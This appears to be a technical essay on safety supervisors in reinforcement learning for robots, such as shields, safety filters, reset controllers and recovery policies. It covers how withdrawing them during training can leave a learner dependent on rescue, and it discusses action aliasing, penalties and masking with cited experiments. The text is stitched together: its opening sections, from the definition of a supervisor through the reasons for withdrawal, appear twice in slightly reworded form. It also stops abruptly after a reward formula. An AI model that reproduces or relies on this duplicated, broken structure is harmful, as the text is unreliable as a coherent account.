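# Gradually withdrawing safety supervisors during reinforcement learning training

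## What a safety supervisor does during training, and why it is withdrawn

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the action turned out, and over many repetitions comes to favour actions that earn more. Mistakes are a normal part of this process and do no harm in a simulator, but a real robot that falls may not be able to get up. Engineers therefore often add a *safety supervisor*, a mechanism outside the program that blocks its dangerous actions, takes over the controls or returns it to a safe position. In gradual withdrawal, the supervisor intervenes less and less as training goes on, until the program acts alone. The main question about any such scheme is whether the program then behaves safely or fails because the supervisor had been catching its mistakes.

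### The learner and its limits

The program in training is the *learner*. At each time step it observes a *state* (for a robot, its position, speed and joint angles), picks an *action*, and receives a reward along with the next state. The rule by which it picks is its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A run from start to finish is an episode, and training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards in it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the usual form, in which later rewards count for less:

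$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now is worth about 0.86 today.

The *value of an action*, $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Some algorithms estimate these values and pick the action with the highest. Others adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, along the *policy gradient*:

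$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The method runs the policy, measures the return, and raises the probability of actions that went with high returns. It assumes that the learner chose every action $a_t$, which is false when a supervisor changes some of them.

Nothing so far treats safety as separate from reward. The standard remedy is the *constrained Markov decision process*, a Markov decision process being the formal name for the loop of states, actions and rewards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a maximisation with a limit attached:

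$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \xi$$

$V_r$ is the expected return, $V_c$ is the expected total of a second signal called the cost, and $\xi$ is the limit on $V_c$. In a common version, the cost is 1 at every step the learner spends in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, so $V_c$ is the expected number of *violations*. If a fall ends the episode and costs are not discounted, $\xi = 0.01$ allows an average of one fall per hundred episodes.

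A limit like this applies to the policy that comes out of training, so it doesn't protect the robot during the first thousand episodes, when the policy does not yet meet it. Wachi and colleagues also list stricter versions that require safety at every step with probability 1, which researchers have used for problems such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. But as Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer*, nobody can guarantee that much during training without prior knowledge of how the system moves. The supervisor uses such knowledge to keep the robot safe while it trains.

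### One robot near a ledge

For example, a small legged robot might be trained on a raised platform, with a reward that grows as it nears a dock at the far end. The shortest route runs along an unguarded ledge. Early in training its policy is close to random, so without help it will fall off many times.

A *shield* permits or blocks individual actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set out the original framework in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "the robot never leaves the platform") and a coarse model of how the robot moves. Before training starts, an algorithm models the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings and finds the states from which the robot can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe the calculation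 in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with the set of forbidden states, adds every state from which the surroundings can force the robot into that set, and repeats until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are safe, and the shield permits only actions that keep the robot within them. The calculation works backwards from the forbidden states because some states make a violation unavoidable before it happens. For example, a running robot needs room to stop, so the shield has to forbid running some distance before the platform's edge.

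A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, which at the ledge are "forward", "back" and "away from the edge". A *post-shield* checks the action the learner proposes and replaces a step over the edge with a safe step. When actions are continuous, such as joint speeds, engineers usually call the shield a *safety filter*, and it executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. One way to define "safe" here is with a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) builds its filter on the requirement that $h$ after a step be at least $\rho$ times $h$ before it, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the distance to the ledge and $\rho = 0.9$, a robot 50 cm away may move at most 5 cm closer in one step.

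Two results in the original framework count against withdrawing the shield. The first concerns reward. When a post-shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what reward to attach to the proposal that the robot never carried out. If the learner receives the reward of the safe replacement, a robot that proposes to walk off the ledge is rewarded for walking along it, and nothing corrects the proposal. Punishing the proposal helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe actions may still remain in the final policy. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either rule. The second result concerns convergence. Their argument that learning still converges treats the shield and the environment as one combined environment, which works only if the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule. A shield that fades during training breaks this condition. Könighofer and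 colleagues repeat the condition and also suggest that a shield could relax its constraints as the learner becomes more proficient. The suggestion doesn't contradict the condition, but a designer who follows it loses the proof, at least until the shield stops changing.

A *reset controller* changes the robot's state but not its actions. The robot can walk up to the edge of the platform, and when a *trigger* fires (here, a foot within 5 cm of the drop), the controller moves it back to the middle. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the reset controller is an industrial arm that holds a small humanoid by four elastic ropes. The arm lifts the humanoid back into position when the humanoid's torso tips too far or the force sensor registers a large sideways pull. A reset controller can also be software. Daneshmand and colleagues describe earlier work by Eysenbach and colleagues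 in which a second policy learns to return the robot to its start, and takes over when its value estimate predicts that the robot will soon be unable to return.

A *recovery policy* is a separate controller that takes control for several steps and then returns it to the learner. In *SafeExplorer*, the learner acts inside a safe region, the set of states within some distance $d$ of a nominal posture, and the recovery policy acts everywhere outside it. On the platform, when the robot strays past a line 30 cm from the edge, the recovery policy walks it back to the centre and the learner resumes. Designers draw such regions cautiously, so takeovers happen far more often than falls would have without them. Takeovers can also fail, and 8.7% of them ended in a fall on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot in the study. Because of takeovers, the training data come from a *mixed policy*, partly the learner's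 behaviour and partly the recovery controller's.

The broadest category is the *teacher*, which may act for the learner, advise it, or choose which intervention applies. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), the learner acts until its safety cost passes a threshold, and the teacher then acts for the rest of the episode. If our robot loitered near the edge until it passed the threshold, a teacher that already walks competently would finish the trip. A teacher can also choose which of several reset controllers to use at each stage of training.

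### Reasons to take the supervisor away

Some supervisors have to be withdrawn because the robot can't take them outside the laboratory. One example is the arm that supported Hu and colleagues' humanoid by ropes. The humanoid, 56 cm tall and weighing 3.4 kg, practised on a treadmill while the arm came down by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, until the ropes carried almost nothing. When the researchers instead kept the arm at its high setting throughout training, the reward rose quickly because the ropes did part of the balancing, but it collapsed when they lowered the arm for evaluation. With the arm low from the start, the robot fell so often early on that it improved more slowly. Each comparison used three random seeds, and because the ropes stayed attached throughout, none is quite a *test without support*, meaning an evaluation with every supervisor switched off. They do show that a robot can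 come to depend on a supervisor and perform badly when part of the support is removed.

A deployed robot may also lack the computing time or accurate information that a filter needs. Yang and colleagues argue that run-time filters suit humanoid robots badly, because a humanoid has little spare computing power and only a noisy estimate of its own state. They therefore filter actions in simulation and deploy the policy without the filter, and they report that a Unitree G1 humanoid climbed stairs and avoided obstacles that way. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoids for forceful manipulation by a similar route, notes that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee that an ideal filter would give.

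Another reason to withdraw a supervisor is that it can make the learner too cautious, though the evidence for this is mixed. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated delivery drone has to get past buildings in gusty wind. With a shield that tolerates no risk, the drone learns to fly the long way round and ends with a lower reward. With shields that tolerate a 3% or 5% chance of collision within 20 steps, it learns to use the gap between the buildings, learns faster, and gets a higher reward. But it also gets a higher reward than a drone trained with no shield, so the result supports loosening the shield rather than removing it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained and deployed with the same filter can reach the same long-run performance as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. If that is right,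 filtering does not in itself reduce long-run performance, and the losses come from filters that forbid safe actions.

The last reason for withdrawing the supervisor is to simplify verification. A learner that acts alone is one controller to check, whereas a learner with a supervisor is two controllers plus the rule for switching between them. This seems to me the weakest of the three reasons when the supervisor is a shield, since Alshiekh and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. They say that a learned policy is often too complicated to analyse, while a shield for a few critical rules may be manageable.

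## What a safety supervisor does during training, and why it is withdrawn

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action turned out, and over many repetitions it comes to favour actions that earn more. Mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot that falls may not get up again. Engineers therefore often add a *safety supervisor*, a mechanism outside the learning program that blocks its dangerous actions, takes over the controls or returns it to a safe state. Under gradual withdrawal, the supervisor intervenes less and less as training goes on, until the program acts alone. The main question about any such scheme is whether the program then behaves safely, or fails because the supervisor had been catching its mistakes.

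### The learner and its limits

The program in training is the *learner*. At each time step it observes a *state* (for a robot, its position, speed and joint angles), picks an *action*, and receives a reward along with the next state. The rule by which it picks is its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A run from start to finish is an episode, and training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards in it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the usual form, in which later rewards count for less:

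$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now is worth about 0.86 today.

The *value of an action*, $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Some algorithms estimate these values and pick the action with the highest. Others adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, along the *policy gradient*:

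$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The method runs the policy, observes the return, and shifts probability towards the actions associated with high returns. It assumes that the learner chose every $a_t$, which is no longer true when a supervisor changes actions.

Nothing so far treats safety as separate from reward. The standard remedy is the *constrained Markov decision process*, a Markov decision process being the formal name for the loop of states, actions and rewards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a maximisation with a limit attached:

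$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \xi$$

$V_r$ is the expected return, $V_c$ is the expected total of a second signal, the cost, and $\xi$ is the limit on $V_c$. Often the cost is 1 at every step the learner spends in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, so $V_c$ is the expected number of *violations*. If a fall ends the episode and costs are not discounted over time, $\xi = 0.01$ allows one fall per hundred episodes on average.

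A limit like this applies to the policy that training produces. It doesn't protect the robot during the first thousand episodes, when the policy does not yet meet it. Wachi and colleagues also list stricter versions that require safety at every step with probability 1, which researchers have used for problems such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. But as Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer*, nobody can guarantee this during training without prior knowledge of how the system moves. The supervisor brings that knowledge into training.

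### One robot near a ledge

A small legged robot might be trained to reach a dock at the far end of a raised platform. Its reward grows as it nears the dock, and the shortest route runs along an unguarded ledge. Early in training its policy is close to random, so without help the robot will fall off many times.

A *shield* supervises individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) set out the original framework. The designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "the robot never leaves the platform") and a coarse model of how the robot moves. Before training starts, an algorithm models the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings and works out where the robot can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues,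 2025) describes the calculation. The algorithm starts with the set of forbidden states, adds every state from which the surroundings can force the robot into that set whatever it does, and repeats until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are safe, and the shield permits only actions that keep the robot in them. The algorithm works backwards because a robot can lose the ability to avoid a forbidden state before it reaches one. A running robot, for example, needs room to stop, so the shield has to forbid running some way short of the platform's edge.

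A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, which at the ledge would be "forward", "back" and "away from the edge". A *post-shield* checks the action the learner proposes and substitutes a safe step if the proposed one would go over the edge. When actions are continuous, such as joint speeds, engineers usually speak of a *safety filter*, which executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. One way to define "safe" here is with a control barrier function, whose value $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that $h$ after a step be at least $\rho$ times $h$ before it, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the distance to the ledge and $\rho = 0.9$, a robot 50 cm away may move at most 5 cm closer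 in one step.

In the original framework, when a post-shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what reward to attach to the action the robot proposed but never carried out. If the learner receives the reward of the safe replacement, a robot that proposes to walk off the ledge is rewarded for walking along it, and nothing corrects the proposal. Punishing the proposal helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe actions may still survive into the final policy. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either rule.

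Their other result is that learning still converges with a shield. The proof treats the shield and the environment as one combined environment, which works only if the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule. Könighofer and colleagues repeat this condition and also suggest that a shield could relax its constraints as the learner becomes more proficient. A shield that fades in this way breaks the condition, so the proof does not apply, at least until the fading stops.

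A *reset controller* changes the robot's state rather than its action. It lets the robot approach the edge of the platform, and when a *trigger* fires (here, a foot within 5 cm of the drop), it moves the robot back to the middle. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an industrial arm holds a small humanoid by four elastic ropes and lifts it to restart the exercise when its torso tips too far or the force sensor registers a large horizontal pull. A reset controller can also be software. Daneshmand and colleagues describe earlier work by Eysenbach and colleagues in which a second policy learns to return the robot to its start, and takes over when its own value estimate predicts that the robot will be unable to return.

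A *recovery policy* is a separate controller that takes over for several steps and then returns control to the learner. In *SafeExplorer*, the learner acts inside a safe region, the set of states within some distance $d$ of a nominal posture, and the recovery policy acts everywhere outside it. If the robot on the platform crosses a line 30 cm from the edge, the recovery policy walks it back to the centre and the learner resumes. Designers draw these regions cautiously, so takeovers happen far more often than falls would have without them. Takeovers can also fail, and 8.7% of them ended in a fall on one of the study's simulated robots, a four-legged body called Ant. The training data therefore come from a *mixed policy*, which combines the learner's behaviour with the recovery policy's.

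The broadest category is the *teacher*, which may act for the learner, guide it, or choose which intervention applies. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), the learner acts until its safety cost passes a threshold, and the teacher then acts for the rest of the episode. If the robot on the platform spent too long near the edge, it would pass the threshold, and a teacher that could already walk well would take over. A teacher can also choose which of several reset controllers is active at each stage of training.

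### Reasons to take the supervisor away

Some supervisors have to be withdrawn because they are unavailable after training. The arm that Hu and colleagues used, for example, stays in the laboratory. Their humanoid, 56 cm tall and weighing 3.4 kg, practised on a treadmill while the arm came down by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, until the ropes carried almost nothing. They also trained the robot with the arm fixed at its high setting. The reward climbed quickly because the ropes did part of the balancing, but it collapsed when the researchers lowered the arm for evaluation, which shows that the robot had come to depend on the support. With the arm low from the start, the robot fell so often early on that it improved more slowly. These comparisons rest on three random seeds each, and the ropes stayed attached throughout, so none is quite a *test without support*, meaning an evaluation with every supervisor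 switched off.

A run-time filter may also lack computing time or good information. Yang and colleagues argue that such filters are poorly suited to humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state. They therefore filter actions in simulation and deploy the policy without the filter, and they report that a Unitree G1 humanoid climbed stairs and avoided obstacles this way. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoids for forceful manipulation in a similar way, acknowledges that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee that an ideal filter would give.

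Another reason to withdraw a supervisor is that it can make the learner too cautious, though the evidence for this is mixed. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated delivery drone has to get past buildings in the wind. With a shield that tolerates no risk, the drone learns to fly the long way round and ends with a lower reward. With shields that tolerate a 3% or 5% chance of collision within 20 steps, it learns to use the gap between the buildings, learns faster, and earns more reward. But it also does better with these looser shields than a drone trained with no shield, so the result supports loosening the shield but hardly supports removing it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained and deployed with the same filter can reach the same long-run performance as one trained with the safety constraints in mind.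 On that account, filtering need not reduce long-run performance, and the problem is filters that forbid safe actions.

Withdrawing the supervisor can also simplify verification, because a learner that acts alone is one controller to check, whereas a learner with a supervisor is two controllers plus the rule for switching between them. This argument is weak when the supervisor is a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a learning algorithm is often too complex to analyse from the inside, while a shield for a few critical rules may be manageable to analyse.

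There is no clear reason to withdraw a supervisor that takes little compute to run, works outside the laboratory, and guards against irreversible harm. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to play against opponents, treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the learner adapts its tactics to the filter and learns to avoid needless overrides. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise assume that their recovery policy stays on.

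### Control, guidance and a falling intervention rate

An *intervention* occurs when the supervisor changes the learner's action or state, and the *intervention rate* is the share of steps or episodes in which this happens. A falling rate does not necessarily mean that the supervisor is being withdrawn.

Withdrawing *control* means narrowing the conditions under which the supervisor may act. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a study of small racing cars that learn on board, uses a simple *withdrawal schedule*, a rule for reducing the supervisor's influence. A filter stops the car when its heading deviates too far from the reference line. The permitted angle widens by a fixed amount after each completed lap and narrows by the same amount each time the car leaves the track.

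Withdrawing *guidance* means turning down a signal that tells the learner what to do, such as a bonus for imitating a teacher. Guidance does not stop anybody from falling off anything. *HULK* has both parts side by side. The filter changes the robot's commands, and a separate reward term shrinks as the gap grows between what the policy proposed and what the filter let through. A designer could fade that reward term and keep the filter at full strength, or do the reverse, and the two experiments would test different things. (*HULK* itself fades neither, and drops both at deployment.)

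The third possibility is that the learner has improved while the supervisor has stayed the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case. The learner steers a simulated car through a controlled drift by proposing, ten times a second, how sharply the car should curve. The filter predicts the car's motion ten steps ahead and finds the curvature closest to the proposal that keeps the car within 1.5 m of the path and within 0.2 radians of its heading. These limits stay the same throughout training. Early on, the filter corrects the proposals heavily, and the car still strays so far that episodes end prematurely. Midway through training, the corrections are fewer and the episodes longer. By the later stages, the proposals are smooth and need little correction.

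Zhou and colleagues suggest that one could omit the filter after sufficient training to save computing time, but they never test a filter-trained learner driving alone. Their comparison planners without a filter also trained without one. Small corrections are weak evidence that the learner could drive safely alone, because the filter kept the car near the path and the corrections cover only places the learner reached with its help. Rare corrections may also be the important ones. If the learner needed rescuing on one step in a thousand, independently each time, it would have about a 16% chance of needing rescue at least once in one of the study's 180-step episodes.

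### Three quantities to measure

The first measure is *violations during training*, the number of times the robot fell while learning with the supervisor on. The second is *violations after support ends*, which is $V_c$ for the learner's policy alone, counted in a test without support. The third is *task return*, $V_r$, which measures how well the robot does the job.

A robot that stands still in the middle of the platform commits no violations on either count but never reaches the dock. A robot trained behind a permanent shield may commit no violations during training, yet learn a policy that would take it off the ledge once the shield was removed. High return doesn't prove that a policy is safe either. In a grid world with lava in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner without a shield settled at a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout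 training.

Returns, like violations, need to be reported with a clear statement of who was acting. Daneshmand and colleagues use separate symbols for the return of the mixed policy and the return of the learner alone, and only the first is visible during training. A learning curve recorded with the supervisor on therefore measures the learner and supervisor together. Measuring the learner's own return requires a separate test with the supervisor off.

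## Choosing what the learner is taught by each intervention

Whether a robot falls after its supervisor is removed depends largely on how the training algorithm recorded the steps where the supervisor overrode the robot. Each of these steps has two actions, the one the robot proposed and the one it executed, but only one outcome. The designer can credit the outcome to the proposed action, credit it to the executed action, subtract a penalty from the reward, or mask the unsafe action so that the robot cannot choose it.

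### How a rescued learner comes to depend on rescue

Suppose that at one point on the ledge the robot can either step over the edge or step along it, and that a post-shield replaces the first action with the second. If the algorithm credits the outcome to the action the robot proposed, the two actions end up with the same value.

A common way to turn values into behaviour is the *softmax* rule:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

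The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the robot favours the better action. At a low temperature it nearly always picks that action, and at a high temperature it picks almost at random. Two actions of equal value get equal probability at any temperature, so the robot proposes to walk off the ledge half the time. The shield prevents these falls while it is on. If the route has three such points, the robot gets past all of them without an unsafe proposal in $(1/2)^3$, or 12.5%, of episodes. Without the shield, it falls in the other 87.5%.

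The robot's value estimates are correct as long as the shield is there, because proposing to step off the ledge is then harmless. More training of the same kind would not change them.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When actions are continuous, it affects whole ranges of proposals. If a safety filter lets the robot move at most 5 cm closer to the ledge, proposals of 6 cm, 20 cm and 60 cm all become the same 5 cm step and earn the same return. A robot that proposes 60 cm therefore gets no sign that 20 cm would be better. Markgraf and colleagues find that aliasing does more harm when designers build the filter into the policy and pass the gradient through it, because a small change in how far the proposal overshoots doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

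The learner also comes to depend on the supervisor because the supervisor keeps it away from dangerous places and so gives it no practice at getting out of them. Even a robot that rarely proposes an unsafe action may not know what to do after it proposes one.

### Crediting the proposal or the executed action

Crediting the proposed action is the simplest choice, and for some algorithms it is the only sound one. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from actions that its current policy chose, as the policy gradient requires, so *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) says it must store the proposed action. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from actions that another rule chose, so it may store the executed action and treat the filter as an expert. The paper warns that the learner may grow dependent on the filter, but its experiments assume that the filter stays on, in which case dependence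 does no harm.

If the algorithm credits the executed action, it records that the robot stepped along the ledge. It then learns an accurate value for that step, but it never records the step over the edge, whose value stays where it was before training. Suppose all values start at zero. If the step along the ledge is worth 10, the step over the edge looks much worse and the robot avoids it, by luck. If the robot is penalized for every second it spends on the platform, so that the step along the ledge is worth −3, the step over the edge looks better, and a softmax robot at temperature 1 would propose it 95% of the time.

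In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm that estimates the value of each action by assuming the best available choice afterwards. They prove that when Q-learning credits executed actions, it converges to the true values for the world without a supervisor, which are the values a designer who plans to remove the supervisor would want. However, the proof requires the learner to execute every action in every state again and again. A permanent shield prevents this for the unsafe actions, the only ones for which the result would matter here.

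The results can be much worse with on-policy algorithms. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, supervisor and recording rule, and evaluated each agent with its supervisor on and off. One task was to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps. When PPO, an on-policy algorithm, credited the executed actions, the supervisor still had to step in about 28 times per episode after training, and without it the pendulum went out of bounds after 65 steps on average. PPO agents that credited the proposed actions lasted all 200 steps without the supervisor, as did agents that credited the executed actions but trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm.

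Many modern algorithms, including SAC, train an *actor* network that proposes actions and a *critic* network that estimates their value. Advice conflicts on which action the critic should learn from when the safety filter intervenes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that the critic should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the actor improves by using the critic's value estimates for its proposals, but a critic that learns only from executed actions has never trained on the proposals the filter replaced. In that study's experiments with a penalty for interventions, one of ten runs stalled with an executed-action critic and none of ten with a proposed-action critic, which is too small a difference to settle the matter. Without the penalty, four of ten runs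 stalled from the start.

### Penalties and masks

A penalty breaks the tie at the ledge. Suppose the algorithm credits the proposal but subtracts 5 whenever the shield intervenes. Both actions still lead to the same place, so their values now differ by exactly 5. At temperature 1 the robot proposes the unsafe step with probability

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{1 + e^{-5}} \approx 0.0067$$

With three such points per episode, the robot would fall in about 2% of episodes without the shield, down from 87.5%. This reduction depends on the size of the penalty relative to the temperature. With a penalty of 1, the robot would still take the unsafe step with a probability of 27% at each point and fall in 61% of episodes.

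A flat penalty works when there are only two actions. But if a filter shortens steps to a limit of 5 cm, a flat penalty treats proposals of 6 cm and 60 cm the same. With a penalty proportional to the correction, the learner's reward increases as its proposals get closer to the limit. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with proportional penalties have often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none, and that experiments on real quadrotors support this. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest getting more information from each discrete intervention by having the learner submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one, and the algorithm can penalise every unsafe action ranked above it.

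Penalties teach the learner to avoid safe actions when the supervisor is too cautious. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a safety check with hard guarantees may reject safe actions, though it never accepts an unsafe one. While the supervisor is on, a mistaken rejection blocks a single action. If the rejection also carries a penalty, the learner will keep avoiding that action after the supervisor is removed. Penalties still improved training in the paper's benchmark, in which agents balanced a pendulum and stabilised a quadrotor.

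Masking is what a pre-shield does. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the usual definition, in which $S(s,a)$ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, S(s,a)}{Z}$$

If the robot's own policy gives probability 0.5 to the step over the edge, 0.3 to the step along it and 0.2 to a step back, the mask changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The robot then never takes the step over the edge, so it gets no data about it. If the underlying 0.5 is still there when the mask is removed, the robot will step over the edge half the time. Masking therefore has the same weakness as crediting the executed action, since the unsafe action keeps whatever value it had. Some recovery schemes likewise leave rescued steps out of the policy gradient, or train the learner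 to imitate successful rescues. However, a designer can combine a mask with a penalty by lowering the value of every action the mask removes, even though the learner never proposed it.

### Penalties in a spacecraft docking task

Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments show how unreliable a penalty can be. A simulated spacecraft must approach another while obeying a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. In one set of runs, the supervisor simulated each action the agent proposed and switched to a backup controller if the predicted result was unsafe. The agents in these comparisons trained with PPO.

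In the two-dimensional version, agents trained without a penalty docked successfully in 92% of episodes with the supervisor on and 34% with it off. Agents trained with a penalty had a smaller drop, from 73% to 46%, but both groups committed about 148 violations per episode with the supervisor off. The penalty helped much more in the three-dimensional version. With the supervisor off, agents trained with the penalty docked in 92% of episodes and committed about one violation per episode, while agents trained without it docked in 44% and committed about 152. Results also varied between random seeds. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a supervisor sometimes becomes dependent on it, and that a penalty makes this less likely.

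The size of the penalty may be part of the explanation. Each step of intervention subtracted 0.001 from the reward, while docking added 1, so even a hundred such steps took away only a tenth of the reward for docking. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of penalty size to future work.

They also trained agents with no supervisor and penalised them for actual violations. In the two-dimensional task, these agents docked in 93% of unsupported episodes, with about one violation each. Across the whole study, this was the most effective way to train an agent to act alone. They recommend a supervisor with a penalty only where training itself has to be safe.

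### Snakes trained behind a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar question on a much harder task, with a far larger penalty. Two snakes move through a maze of corridors, and a snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting the other snake off. For each corridor at a crossing, the shield calculates the lowest probability of a collision within the next 15 steps that the snake could achieve after entering it. The shield blocks the corridor if that probability is above a threshold. An *informed* shield also gives the learner a reward of −100 for every corridor it blocks.

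The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. In the main experiment, it received rewards of 10 for an apple and 100 for a win, and penalties of 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. This scoring encouraged it to take risks near the other snake. The researchers trained it in four ways, then had each resulting policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

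| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 1% risk, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Shield at 1% risk, penalty of 100 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield at 50% risk, penalty of 100 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four policies did about equally well, so they had learned the rest of the game to a similar standard. Without it, the policy that had trained unshielded won most often. Adding the penalty to the strict shield recovered 78 of the 172 wins lost through shielded training. Ranking the policies by their learning curves would have given the opposite order, because every shielded learner earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. A second learner, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, also had the fewest collisions when trained without a shield. The published figures don't include the spread across repeated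 training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

For learners without a penalty, the explanation is the same as in the ledge example. A blocked corridor never produces a bad outcome, so the learner gets no signal that it is worse than an open one. For learners with a penalty, Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It falls on an action that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded learner loses 100 when it crashes. The early timing may make it harder for the network to connect the penalty with the danger.

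This explanation does not work in the ledge example, because the penalty arrives at once and lowers the value of the blocked action by the full amount, whether the fall would have come one step later or fifteen. With a penalty of 100 at temperature 1, the robot would almost never propose the unsafe step. But the robot can store a separate value for every action in every state, whereas the snake's network has to generalise. The network must recognise crossings where the risk over 15 steps exceeds 1%, which depends on where both snakes' bodies lie and what the opponent is likely to do. A body directly ahead is easier to recognise. The explanation is therefore plausible for a neural network, but more because the danger is hard to recognise than because it is delayed.

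Comparing the two thresholds gives a rough test of the paper's explanation that early penalties were the main problem. The looser shield intervenes only when a collision is more likely than not, so the actions it penalises should be more obviously dangerous. If the explanation were right, the looser shield should have produced the safer policy, but its policy won 741 games, compared with 776 for the strict shield's. The difference is small enough to be luck in the 1,000 games, and the looser shield also blocks fewer corridors and so gives fewer penalties. Still, the result doesn't support the explanation.

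I think missing experience is at least as good an explanation. A snake trained behind a strict shield has rarely been in danger, and one wrong turn puts it in a position that the shield had always kept it out of. The unshielded snake has been in such positions many times and has sometimes escaped. The number of dangerous decisions matters too. With 24 dangerous points per episode instead of three, the ledge robot with the penalty of 5 would fall in about 15% of episodes.

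### A filter dropped at once

Yang and colleagues report a much better outcome with CBF-RL (October 2025), in which they drop the training filter in a single step. During training they also add a reward for safe proposals, which has two parts:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = \min\big(\nabla h \cdot v + \alpha h,\; 0\big) + \Big(e^{-\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2 / \sigma^2} - 1\Big)$$

Here $v$ is the velocity the policy proposed, $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the velocity the filter returned, and $h$ is the control barrier function, which equals the distance to an obstacle when one is near. The first part is zero if the proposal satisfies the safety condition and otherwise equals minus the shortfall. The second part lies between −1 and 0 and falls as the filter's correction grows.

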